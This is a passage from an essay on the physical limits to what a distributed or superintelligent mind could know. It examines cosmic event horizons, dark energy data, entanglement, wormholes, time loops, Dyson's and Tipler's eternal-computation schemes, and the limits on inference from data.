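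ATLAS uses a "trigger" system to decide what to keep. In the collider's run from 2015 to 2018, special electronics had about 2.5 microseconds to roughly assess each crossing, and passed on at most 100,000 a second. Signals travelling along the cables used up part of that time, and the detector had to hold about 100 crossings in temporary memory during the wait. Ordinary computers then examined the crossings the electronics had passed on more closely and kept around 1,000 a second. The experiment permanently recorded about one crossing in 40,000.

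Most of the rest were collisions of familiar kinds, and a larger budget would have saved more of them. But the physicists had to decide in advance what would count as interesting, so they may have thrown away something they had not thought to look for. These collisions took place inside the instrument, well within its past light cone, and its sensors responded to them, but nobody can now find out what most of the sensors registered. Premise 2, that a mind has the information wherever a part of it runs, fails here even though the part is in the right place.

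Lloyd describes a similar bottleneck inside a single memory. At a trillion bits a second, reading through 10²³ bits would take thousands of years. Many parallel links would help, but a larger region has less surface for them to pass through relative to its volume. If sensors fill a region evenly, doubling its width multiplies their data by eight but its surface area by only four.

### Growth without end

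Each of these limits applies to a particular region, channel or supply of energy, and none of them restricts how many regions a mind can occupy. If a mind added a kilogram of memory every year, and placed each new store far enough from the rest to avoid gravitational collapse, its storage capacity would eventually exceed any fixed amount.

The limit on information in a finite region, which Genewein and colleagues cite against omniscience, therefore applies to any mind at any given time, but it doesn't rule out a mind that grows for ever. In a universe that stayed the same size and had matter everywhere, such a mind could keep sending out probes and receiving their reports. It would become extremely slow, but premise 4 would still hold. Refuting the premise requires showing that a mind can reach only a finite amount of matter, however long it keeps going.

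### The event horizon

The expansion of the universe may provide that limit. Distant galaxies are moving away from us at speeds proportional to their distance, and since the late 1990s astronomers have had evidence that the expansion is accelerating. They call the unknown cause dark energy. If its density stays constant while matter thins out, distances will eventually grow exponentially:

a(t) = a₀e^(Ht)

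Here a(t) is the scale of the universe at time t, a₀ is its scale today, and H is the rate of expansion, about 70 kilometres a second for every 3.26 million light years. At a distance of c/H, about 14 billion light years, space is carrying galaxies away from us at the speed of light. This boundary is an event horizon. If a star beyond it explodes today, its light will never reach us, whereas news of the broken mast on Mars reached Earth after 12 minutes.

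In 2004 Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, used the horizon to calculate how much information a civilisation could ever process, starting with how far it could reach. On a map that expands with the universe, galaxies keep their places, and light covers less of the map each year. The total distance light can ever cover, the horizon distance, is finite and equals c/H at today's scale. A machine that goes out at nearly the speed of light and sends something home must fit both journeys into that distance. It can therefore use only matter that is now within half the horizon distance, about 7 billion light years, a region with one eighth of the volume inside the horizon.

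Krauss and Starkman then imagined a shell of machines that spreads outwards and copies itself as it goes. The machines convert the matter they meet into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate almost at once, and beam the energy home. The expansion of space stretches the radiation on the way and weakens it. If x is the matter's present distance as a fraction of c/H, the share of the energy that arrives is

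(1 − 2x)/(1 − x)

Matter that is now 3.5 billion light years away delivers two thirds of its energy. At 5.6 billion light years it delivers one third, and at 7 billion it delivers none.

Krauss and Starkman calculate that the total collectable energy is 1/64 of the energy of the matter now within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. One factor of 1/8 comes from the reachable volume and another from losses. The second factor looks too severe, because averaging the formula above over the reachable volume gives 36% rather than 12.5%. The calculation seems to count the thinning of matter without the matching growth in volume. Correcting this would raise the total nearly threefold. Krauss and Starkman note that allowing for the matter in today's universe, which their simplest formula ignores, would roughly double the total, but it would remain finite after either change.

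The last step turns energy into bits. An event horizon gives off faint radiation, just as a black hole does, with a temperature of

T = ħH/(2πk_B)

This temperature is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and a computer can't stay colder without using energy for cooling. The least energy needed to send a bit through a channel with thermal noise is also k_B T ln 2, which is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules at this temperature. Dividing the harvested energy by this amount gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future.

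Even a reversible computer, which would not have to use this energy for each step, could store only a limited amount of information. Krauss and Starkman get the same figure by calculating how much information the harvested energy could store at the horizon's temperature. The computer could keep rearranging those bits, but it would have no room for more.

Krauss and Starkman remark that the figure is comparable to Lloyd's earlier estimate, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, of all the computation the observable universe could have performed so far. Although the figure is enormous, 399 doublings from a single bit would reach it. At one doubling every 18 months, the computer industry's rule of thumb known as Moore's law, that takes about 600 years, and they conclude that no civilisation could keep up such growth for longer.

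### Processors that lose contact

The calculation so far brings all the energy to one place, whereas a distributed mind would leave its processors where the matter is. They could use the matter on the spot and send home only their results, which would avoid the loss of energy in transit. Krauss and Starkman considered this too. The difficulty is that each processor has a deadline, after which its messages can no longer reach the centre. A processor at distance x has

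t = (1/H) ln((1 − x)/x)

to work after it arrives. Since 1/H is about 14 billion years, a processor in a galaxy that is now 1.4 billion light years away has about 31 billion years. One in a galaxy at 3.5 billion light years has about 15 billion, and one at 7 billion light years has no time at all.

To find the total, they multiplied each processor's working time by Lloyd's maximum speed for its energy, assumed that each operation handles about one bit, and added up the results. They got about one sixth of the central total. Their printed formulas give one sixth only if the factor ln 2 is left out of the central figure. With it included, they give about one ninth. Spreading out lowers the total in this universe because the centre can store its energy and use it as slowly as needed, while the distant processors have to use theirs quickly.

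Krauss and Starkman found one exception, which arises if dark energy grows stronger with time. The horizon then moves closer and its temperature rises, so it is better to compute early than to wait for energy to reach a central computer. In that case, distributed computing can do up to ten billion times better than central computing, at least for one rate of strengthening they tried. But the limits on both are much stricter than with constant dark energy.

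A defender of premise 4 could drop the assumption that the mind has a centre. Space may be infinite, so perhaps a mind could keep spreading from galaxy to galaxy, adding parts without limit. If dark energy is constant, though, parts in galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together would eventually pass beyond one another's horizons and lose contact for good. Their combined records might exceed any fixed figure, but no part could ever use more than a finite share, and the separated parts would no longer make up one distributed mind.

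### If dark energy weakens

This conclusion depends on how dark energy behaves in the future. Physicists describe that behaviour with w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If w is exactly −1, the density stays constant as space expands. If w is below −1, the density grows, and if w is above −1, it falls.

The best-known evidence for a change comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, which measures the light of 5,000 objects at a time. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light years. Astronomers measure how large this distance appears at different periods to work out how fast the universe was expanding. In March 2025, *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) reported results from DESI's first three years, based on more than 14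 million galaxies and quasars (the very bright centres of some distant galaxies).

Their test lets w change with the scale of the universe, a, which is 1 today:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

DESI's data alone are consistent with constant dark energy (w₀ = −1, wₐ = 0). According to *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, adding observations of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, favours changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a result like that about once in 500 times. Adding data on exploding stars gives 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue used. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before claiming a discovery.

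The evidence for changing dark energy depends on the catalogue, which is a reason for caution. Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee compared DESI's distances with those from one catalogue of exploding stars and found a disagreement that suggests an error in the measurements. When they allowed for the disagreement, the evidence for change weakened and constant dark energy fitted the data again, as takoekino.pro's *Космологи усомнились в признаках меняющейся темной энергии* reports. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) also reports that a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards a constant.

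Other astronomers are more confident. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, November 2026), Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, says she is "very convinced" that the expansion may differ from what the standard theory predicts. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (November 2026) reports that the final results of another large galaxy survey don't quite fit that theory either. DESI has now mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and the full analysis is expected in 2027, according to Centrum.cz.

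If dark energy is weakening, the effect on Krauss and Starkman's limit depends on how far it weakens:

| Future of dark energy | Event horizon | Limit on information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It grows stronger | Moves closer | Finite, and much lower |
| It stays constant | Stays at a fixed distance | About 10¹²⁰ bits |
| It weakens, but expansion keeps accelerating | Moves away, but the same galaxies stay out of reach | No fixed limit on processing, but finite matter for memory |
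| It fades until acceleration stops for good | None | None from this argument |

If w settles at −0.8, expansion still accelerates, and a mind can still reach only a finite amount of matter. But H keeps falling, which lowers the horizon's temperature and the energy needed to process a bit. If the energy needed per bit halves each time the age of the universe doubles, and the mind uses half of its remaining energy in each doubling period, it can process the same number of bits in every period. There is no last period, so the total has no limit. The mind's memory would still have to fit in a finite amount of matter, so it would probably have to overwrite old records to store new ones.

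If dark energy faded away entirely, the change would be larger. In a universe that contains only matter and is just dense enough to keep slowing without ever collapsing, distances grow in proportion to t^(2/3). The distance light can cover on the expanding map then grows without limit, in proportion to t^(1/3), so every event would eventually enter the mind's past light cone. About a quarter of the energy the machines beamed home would arrive even from the most distant galaxies, so the total energy collected would have no limit either. Krauss and Starkman's argument would therefore not refute Premise 4, although the waits would also grow without limit.

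Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the universe's expansion will reverse and end in a "Big Crunch". A mind would then run out of time before it ran out of space, unless something like the physicist Frank Tipler's scheme for computing ever faster during a collapse could work.

The values of w₀ and wₐ that DESI and its partners favour suggest that dark energy is fading, but the formula is only a convenient way to fit data about the past. For example, with w₀ = −0.8 and wₐ = −0.7, w would rise above −1/3 once the universe reached about 1.7 times its present size, and dark energy would stop speeding up the expansion. The data don't require w to follow the formula that far. Dark energy could weaken for billions of years and then settle at a smaller constant value. That would bring back a fixed event horizon, further away than the present one, and with it a finite limit.

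## Whether entanglement, wormholes or a collapsing universe would lift the limits

A distributed mind has to wait for signals between its parts because nothing travels faster than light, and if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, the mind can reach only a finite amount of matter. Physicists have studied several apparent ways round these limits. Entangled particles stay correlated at any distance, a wormhole might be a shortcut through space, and a signal from the future might deliver an answer before anyone had computed it. A universe that cooled for ever, or collapsed in just the right way, might also allow endless thought.

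### Entangled particles

Suppose a source sends the Earth and Mars stations one photon each from an entangled pair, and each station puts a polarising filter in its photon's path. If the two filters are at the same angle, either both photons pass or both are blocked, and each photon passes half the time. The photons might have left the source with matching instructions, like a pair of gloves posted in separate boxes.

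In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that instructions can't explain what happens at other angles. A later version of his argument is a game in which each station tosses a coin to choose between two angles for its filter. If both coins land heads, the stations win when their results differ, and otherwise they win when their results match. With instructions fixed in advance they can win at most 75% of the time on average, but with entangled photons and well-chosen angles they can win about 85%. In 2015 experimenters confirmed that entangled particles beat the limit on instructions, even when light had no time to carry information about one side's choice to the other. Physicists call this quantum non-locality.

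It would be a signal if Earth's choice of angle changed what Mars saw. Let Earth's filter be at angle α and Mars's at angle β. Quantum mechanics gives these probabilities:

- Both photons pass: ½ cos²(α − β)
- Only the photon at Mars passes: ½ sin²(α − β)

The Mars station sees only its own photon, which passes with probability

½ cos²(α − β) + ½ sin²(α − β) = ½

The total doesn't depend on Earth's angle. The two terms are 3/8 and 1/8 if the filters are 30 degrees apart, and 0 and 1/2 if they are 90 degrees apart, so they add up to 1/2 either way. Mars's results are equally random in both cases, and would be even if Earth didn't measure anything. The no-communication theorem shows that the same holds for every entangled state and anything Earth might do to its half. The stations can see the correlation only after one radios its results to the other, which takes 12 minutes.

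Entanglement could therefore help two parts of a mind coordinate certain choices when a signal has no time to travel between them, as in the coin game. But a part on Mars couldn't use it to send Earth the news that a mast there had broken.

Nor does it allow unlimited storage. Quantum bits, or qubits, look promising because describing n of them takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 qubits that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a measurement doesn't read these numbers out. In 1973 Alexander Holevo proved that if a sender picks message i with probability pᵢ and encodes it in the quantum state ρᵢ, the receiver can learn at most

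χ = S(ρ) − Σ pᵢ S(ρᵢ)

bits, where ρ is the average of the states and S is the quantum version of entropy. For n qubits, χ is never more than n, so 300 qubits deliver at most 300 bits. If the receiver already holds n qubits entangled with the ones sent, n new qubits can deliver 2n bits, but the receiver then needs 2n qubits in all.

Qubits can reduce the communication needed to answer some questions about data held in two places. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis found a method that could check two records of radio noise, each a trillion bits long, for simultaneous bursts by exchanging about a million qubits instead of roughly a trillion ordinary bits. However, it needs about a million messages, each sent after the previous one arrives. If each message took 12 minutes to travel between two planets, the check would take about 23 years, whereas one station could send its entire record by radio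 in just over two days. The method is therefore better suited to a mind whose parts are close together.

### Wormholes

The equations of general relativity allow wormholes, which are tunnels between two distant regions of space. Sandberg points out that a mind could be spread across the universe and remain a cohesive unit with short internal delays if its parts communicated through a network of wormholes. News of the mast might reach Earth within a second. If one end of a wormhole had travelled to a distant galaxy, signals might even pass between that galaxy and Earth after the galaxy had crossed the event horizon, which would remove the strongest objection to premise 4.

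The difficulty is keeping the tunnel open, because gravity tends to pinch it shut before even light can get through. In 1988 Michael Morris and Kip Thorne described a wormhole that would stay open if its throat contained negative energy, meaning less energy than empty space. Quantum physics allows small amounts of this, for example between two metal plates placed very close together. But the topological censorship theorem of 1993 shows that no signal can cross a wormhole under these conditions:

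- Spacetime is nearly flat far from the wormhole.
- The state of the universe at one time determines its state at all others, which excludes time travel.
- The energy that a light ray meets, averaged along its whole path, is never negative.

Negative energy in one spot doesn't violate the third condition, because positive energy elsewhere on the path can outweigh it. Sandberg notes that wormholes might still be possible if one of the conditions fails.

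Physicists have since found such cases. In 2016 Ping Gao, Daniel Jafferis and Aron Wall studied two entangled black holes joined by a wormhole, in a model universe whose space curves differently from ours. Normally, anything that enters such a wormhole is destroyed before it can come out. Gao, Jafferis and Wall showed that a direct interaction between the regions outside the two black holes creates enough negative energy to let a signal through. That interaction requires the two regions to be in contact already by an ordinary route, so a signal sent through the wormhole arrives no sooner than one sent by that route.

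In 2018 Juan Maldacena, Alexey Milekhin and Fedor Popov described a wormhole in a spacetime with three dimensions of space, like ours. It joins two magnetically charged black holes, and charged particles that follow the magnetic field through the tunnel supply the negative energy. A trip through the wormhole takes longer than a trip between its ends through the space outside.

Neither solution is a shortcut, and there may be a general reason. Many physicists suspect that the average energy along a light ray can't be negative if the ray is the fastest route between the places it connects. If so, signals can pass through a wormhole only when the trip outside it is at least as fast.

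Even a traversable wormhole would have a finite capacity, because anything sent through partly cancels the negative energy that holds its throat open. Sandberg estimates a maximum of about 10⁸⁷ bits a second for a wormhole one metre across, but he seems to have mixed up units of mass and energy. His formula for ordinary channels gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸, which is still far more than any mind could plausibly send.

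### Signals from the future

A wormhole could also become a time machine. If one end made a fast round trip, less time would pass for it than for the other end, and a signal might then come out before it went in. Physicists call a path that leads back into its own past a closed timelike curve. Nobody knows whether such curves can exist, and Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics prevent them.

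A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, give two reasons why sending an answer back along such a curve to the moment a computation started wouldn't necessarily give a computer unlimited time to work. First, the idea leaves out what happens if someone receives the answer and then changes the question. Second, a computation that lasts 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years is hardly feasible just because its result arrives early.

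They rely instead on the physicist David Deutsch's 1991 rule that whatever goes round the loop must come back as it started. Suppose a machine receives a bit from the future and sends back the opposite bit. Neither 0 nor 1 is consistent. But if the bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, flipping it leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Deutsch counts this as consistent.

The rule can force the right answer to appear. Suppose a machine has to open a lock with a trillion possible codes, and it receives a code from the future and tries it. If the code works, the machine sends it back unchanged. If it fails, the machine sends back the next code on the list, returning to the first after the last. Receiving a wrong code would be inconsistent, because the machine would send back a different code from the one it received. The right code must therefore arrive, and the machine has to try only that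 one.

Aaronson and Watrous proved that computers with such loops, whether ordinary or quantum, could efficiently solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer without a loop can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One such problem is whether White can force a win within n² moves from a given position on an n × n Go board. The loop carries a single step of the long computation, along with a record of the final answer. Each pass advances the computation by one step, and the last step records the answer and returns to the beginning. The only consistent outcome is that every step is equally likely to be in the loop, always with the right answer recorded.

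That result assumes a limit on the size of the loop. Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, removed the limit and found that the loop could then solve the halting problem. This is the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do for all programs. A machine receives from the future what claims to be a record of the program's first steps and follows three rules:

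1. If the record contains a mistake, send back a record of the first step only.
2. If the record is correct and shows the program stopping, send it back unchanged.
3. If the record is correct but the program is still running, toss a coin and send back either the first step only or the same record with one more step.

If the program eventually stops, the complete record is the only one that can consistently be received. If it never stops, a record of t steps arrives with probability 1/2ᵗ, so the average record is only two steps long. A short, unfinished record therefore proves that the program never stops.

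Aaronson and colleagues showed that even time loops could solve only problems that an ordinary computer could solve if it could look up answers to the halting problem. The loop would also have to be able to carry a record of any length, which the Bekenstein bound rules out for any finite region with finite energy.

Deutsch's rule is disputed. A loop in which the computer never switches on may be just as consistent as one in which it finds the answer. In 2009 Charles Bennett and others objected that the rule doesn't treat a random input as a mixture of the inputs it might be. In 2011 Seth Lloyd and others proposed another model, which keeps only the histories in which the loop returns to its starting state. Under this model, a computer with loops of unlimited size can solve only the problems that ordinary computers can, unless one may also discard all the histories in which a computation never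 finishes.

Extra computing power is also different from extra information about the world. The machine finds the code because it has the lock to test codes on. If W is the state of the mast, X is what the machine receives from its sensors, and Y is its output, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

so the output reveals no more about the mast than the sensor data did. One qualification is that Todd Brun, Jim Harrington and Mark Wilde argued in 2009 that Deutsch's loops could tell apart quantum states that no ordinary measurement can, which would break Holevo's bound. Bennett's objection applies to that claim too.

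A loop could do more if it carried news into the past. Suppose the mast breaks at 12:00, Earth hears about it at 12:12, and Earth sends the report back to itself at 12:01. Earth would then know about the break before any ordinary signal could have arrived. This creates no contradiction, because nothing Earth does at 12:01 can affect Mars before 12:13. However, the amount of news would depend on the loop's capacity, and a loop made from a wormhole couldn't reach back to before the time machine existed.

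### Thinking for ever in the cold

Other proposals accept the speed of light and try to make use of unlimited time. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, considered a universe that expands for ever without accelerating, so that its temperature falls towards absolute zero. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of, so it could move into colder and colder bodies. He also assumed that a copy running at half the temperature would think half as fast. At temperature θ, a mind then uses energy at the rate

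m = k_B f Q θ²

Here f is a constant that sets the speed of thought, and Q measures the mind's complexity by the entropy it produces in one moment of consciousness, about 10²³ bits for a human. Halving the temperature halves the speed of thought but cuts the rate of energy use to a quarter, so each thought takes half as much energy.

The mind can't simply keep cooling, because the most heat it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than its use of energy, and it would eventually be unable to get rid of its waste heat. Dyson proposed that the mind hibernate, waking for a shrinking fraction of the time and continuing to radiate heat while it slept. If both its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), its total amount of thought grows as t^(1/4), without limit. Its use of energy falls as t^(−9/8), fast enough for the total to stay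 finite. Dyson estimated that the energy the sun gives off in about eight hours could support a society as complex as present-day humanity forever.

A mind could think forever and still hold only a limited amount of information. With N bits of memory, it has only 2ᴺ possible states, so three bits allow eight. If nothing from outside disturbs it and it follows fixed rules, it must return to an earlier state after at most 2ᴺ steps and then repeat itself. Even a mind that only counted its own steps would need about log₂ t bits to reach step t, so its memory would have to keep growing.

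Dyson wrote that immortality with a finite memory would be "highly unsatisfactory". A finite number of atoms can make only a finite digital memory, so he suggested storing information in quantities that vary continuously, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expanded, a civilisation could measure the angle to more and more digits. This memory would grow very slowly. If an angle gained one binary digit each time the universe doubled in age, making room for one more 10-bit barometer reading would take ten doublings, or about 14 trillion years. Sandberg objects that the Bekenstein bound applies to this kind of memory too, so a mind confined to a finite region would still repeat itself. If it spread out to avoid that, it would need more energy to send signals between its parts.

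In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman also argue that a hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, and that any clock made of a finite amount of matter will eventually fail with nobody awake to repair it. They add that a civilisation could collect only finite amounts of energy and information in any expanding universe. Their argument about collecting matter covers machines that stay where they are, so it doesn't clearly apply to the spreading shell of machines they considered in later work. Dyson replied in 2001 that they were right if life is digital, but that analogue life could go on for ever.

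Acceleration is a more serious problem for Dyson's plan, because the event horizon's faint radiation sets a minimum temperature. Dyson later said that "in an accelerated universe everything is different". If dark energy stays constant, new information from beyond our supercluster will also stop arriving. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in about 150 billion years, light from galaxies outside the supercluster will be stretched by a factor of more than 5,000. After a little over two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays from those galaxies will have wavelengths longer than the horizon is wide, so nobody will be able to detect them.

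### The Omega Point

Dyson also considered a collapsing universe and concluded that a mind there would need infinite energy to think without limit. Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, set out in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), relies on a source of energy that Dyson left out of his calculation. If the universe collapses faster in some directions than in others, radiation becomes hotter along those directions, and the temperature difference can drive an engine.

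Tipler's limit on the information that a mind could process, as Sandberg gives it, is

I ≤ (1/(k_B ln 2)) ∫ (1/T)(dE/dt) dt

This adds up the energy the mind uses and divides each portion by the minimum cost of a bit at the time. Let τ be the time left before the end. In the last stages of the collapse, the temperature rises in proportion to τ^(−1/3) and the available energy in proportion to τ^(−1), so the mind can use energy at a rate proportional to τ^(−2). The total is then

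I ∝ ∫ τ^(1/3) × τ^(−2) dτ ∝ τ^(−2/3)

which grows without limit as τ approaches zero. Whenever the remaining time shrinks to a thousandth, the energy increases a thousandfold but the cost of a bit only tenfold, so the total goes up a hundredfold. By the last millisecond the mind could have processed 100 times as much as by the last second, and by the last microsecond 10,000 times as much. There is no last moment before the end, so the mind would never have a last thought.

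*Universe creation on a computer* points out that the same integral can also be infinite in a universe that expands for ever. The total energy there is finite, but the energy needed for each bit falls towards zero, as in Dyson's plan. Tipler's version allows more memory because the Bekenstein bound depends on energy multiplied by radius. When the energy grows a thousandfold, the radius shrinks only tenfold, so the mind could store a hundred times as much.

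*Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007) makes the fullest physical case for unbounded access. It claims that life's knowledge must increase to infinity, and that information about every event would be accessible to all observers in the far future. Even so, the amount of information would be finite at every moment before the end of the universe.

The theory requires a universe that is closed, meaning finite in size but without an edge, and that eventually collapses. It must also have no event horizons, since in most collapses distant regions lose contact before the end. Tipler proposes that life steer the collapse so that light can circle the universe, first in one direction and then in another, infinitely many times. In *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*, Tipler, Graber and colleagues constructed a model universe that ends this way without violating the usual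 conditions on energy. The model shows that general relativity allows such an ending, but not that anyone could bring it about. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*, Tipler accepts that such endings make up a vanishingly small share of the possible ones, and that steering towards one would take an infinite number of interventions. He argues that the collapse is chaotic, so small interventions could have large effects.

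The holographic bound, which limits information by surface area, raises another objection. Surface area shrinks to nothing in a collapse, so George Ellis and David Coule concluded that the information must also fall to zero. Tipler replies in *Genesis* that the bound applies only where there are horizons. He calculates that if it covered a whole collapsing universe, the entropy already present in background radiation would exceed the bound at temperatures where physicists still trust the second law of thermodynamics. His reply removes one objection, but nobody knows whether known physics holds at the far higher temperatures near the end of the collapse. Sandberg notes that quantum gravity might make the collapse rebound.

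In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) concludes that this refutes the theory's core assumption. Tipler accepts that the theory is false if the acceleration never ends, but he argues that it must end. According to quantum mechanics, information is never destroyed. Hawking had calculated that black holes evaporate and destroy the information inside them, and in a universe that expanded for ever they would have time to evaporate completely. Tipler concludes that the universe must collapse before that happens. Many physicists never accepted that the information is destroyed, and Hawking gave up the idea in 2004. If the information escapes as a black hole evaporates, as most physicists now think, Tipler's argument gives no reason to expect a collapse.

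Tipler also suggests how the acceleration could stop. He attributes the acceleration to the universe's surplus of matter over antimatter, which he says keeps the Higgs field, the field that gives particles their mass, from settling into its lowest-energy state. Nuclear fusion in the sun turns only 0.7% of hydrogen's mass into energy, and he predicts that our descendants will learn to convert all of it. Using up matter as fuel would cancel the acceleration. But the matter has to disappear everywhere, including more than about 10 billion light years away, farther than our descendants could ever travel. Tipler therefore infers that other civilisations must exist, roughly one in each region of that size, and that they will also burn their matter. The plan depends on all of them doing so, though they can't yet contact one another.

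One piece of evidence he offered for the underlying physics has weakened. In *Genesis* he proposed that the background radiation left over from the early universe isn't ordinary light and hardly slows the most energetic cosmic rays. He cited a Japanese detector that recorded more of these rays than standard theory predicted. In 2008, teams with detectors in Utah and Argentina reported that the rays become much rarer near the energy where standard theory predicts a drop, though physicists still debate the cause of the drop.

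If dark energy weakened enough, the universe could still collapse, but life would have to steer the collapse so that no horizons formed. Sandberg mentions another escape that doesn't need a collapse. If new regions of the universe keep forming, as the physicist Andrei Linde proposed, a mind might move to a younger one through a wormhole before its own region died. Tipler objected that only a finite amount of information could pass into each new region, so the mind's memory couldn't keep growing as it moved.

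## What can be worked out without observing it

No known physics would let a distributed mind receive information faster than light, so much of the world will always be beyond the reach of its instruments. According to Premise 5, the mind can instead work out whatever it does not observe. People sometimes do this. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to there on the first night they looked.

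A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits how far such reasoning can go, just as it limits what a computer with a time loop could reveal about the mast on Mars. Let W be any fact about the world, X all the data a mind has, and Y whatever it computes from X. If Y depends on W only through X, computing Y can't add information about W. To prove this, one splits what X and Y together reveal about W in two ways:

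I(W; X) + I(W; Y | X) = I(W; Y) + I(W; X | Y)

The bar means "for someone who already has". The mind computed Y from X, so someone who already has X learns nothing new about W from Y, and the second term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(W; Y) can't be larger than I(W; X). Le Verrier's success fits this rule because Neptune's gravity had been pulling on Uranus for decades, so the record of Uranus's positions contained information about Neptune before anyone looked for it.

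This still leaves plenty for intelligence to do, because under the inequality, information counts as present in the data however hard it is to extract. A thousand-digit number that is the product of two large primes determines both of them. Nobody could find them with today's ordinary computers, but a mind with enough computing power could. It could also discover mathematics without any data about the world, since the trillionth digit of π is the same wherever one calculates it.

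### A message that no computer can read

A cipher called the one-time pad is the clearest case of data with nothing to extract. Suppose the Mars station wants to send Earth the four bits 1011 in secret. Both stations hold a key of four random bits, 0110. Mars flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1 and sends the result, 1101. Earth flips the same bits back to recover the message.

An eavesdropper who picks up 1101 can try all 16 possible keys. Each key gives a different result, and together the results are all 16 four-bit messages, each exactly once. Since every key was equally likely,

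P(message | signal) = P(message)

The eavesdropper has learned only the length of the message. Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949, and it holds even if the eavesdropper has unlimited computing power. Most ciphers are weaker because their keys are much shorter than the messages. Usually only one such key turns the signal into something sensible, so a mind that could try every key would find the right one. The one-time pad also fails if the stations use a key twice, because combining the two signals cancels the key and reveals where the messages differ.

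One part of a distributed mind might hold a copy of the key. The mind could then read the message, but only because one part had observed the key and sent it to another. If the stations destroyed every copy, the mind could not recover the message by reasoning alone.

### A falling apple

People may overlook most of what their data contain. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues this with a story about a message that is better hidden than most facts. In a world of unusually clever people, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and each change stands for one bit. After seven weeks, 4,194,304 bits have arrived. The pattern nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid. After years of work, people have two main theories. The grid may be a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, or it may be the state of a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by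 fixed rules.

Ten years later a second grid starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional space. The third grid forces a major revision of the physics people have guessed. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepted that one more bit can't, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, that repeating a bit adds no information, and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity reveals nothing about it, as with the one-time pad. But he thought these limits allow far more than people imagine. About four million bits could in principle single out one possibility among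 2⁴¹⁹⁴³⁰⁴, and the equations of general relativity take a few lines to write down.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023. One image rules out a vast number of possible worlds, and a second, in which the apple has turned slightly, could reveal that the world has solid objects in three dimensions. With a third, the mind could begin to detect acceleration. After that each frame adds less, and frame 2,001 is unlikely to contain much that the first 2,000 did not.

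The frames are also poor evidence about gravity. According to Newton, any two masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples shows both moving downwards and neither moving towards the other, because their attraction is far too weak to see. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each one about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of that, because it leaves out a division by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed balls of about 160 kilograms and a case to keep out draughts.

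To explain the apple's fall by Newton's law, the mind would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple was out of view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's is even harder to find. It included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and a bending of starlight near the sun by less than a thousandth of a degree. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its images of the apple and the grass are computer graphics, which neither Newton's nor Einstein's gravity helped to produce.

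Bayes' rule makes the disagreement precise. After a mind has seen data D, the odds of Einstein's theory E against Newton's theory N are

P(E | D) / P(N | D) = [P(D | E) / P(D | N)] × [P(E) / P(N)]

If both theories predict the same pixels, the first factor on the right is 1, and looking at the pixels does not change the odds. Yudkowsky's argument makes it plausible that a clever enough mind could think of the right theory from very little data, but titotal's shows that the mind could not tell from so little data that the theory was right. titotal adds that a real AI would have far more data than a few frames.

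Even a correct theory only partly supports premise 5. The laws of nature seem to be the same everywhere, so a mind could learn them from data gathered in one place. If it worked out gravity from apples falling on Earth, it could predict how objects would fall in another galaxy, but not which objects were there.

### Details that do not travel

Particular facts also leave traces, as Neptune did, and a mind could look for traces of distant events in its own surroundings. Wentworth (2021), in *The Telephone Theorem*, argues that most of the detail is lost on the way. He compares the world to the game of Telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. If M₀ is the original message and Mₙ is what the nth player hears, the data-processing inequality gives

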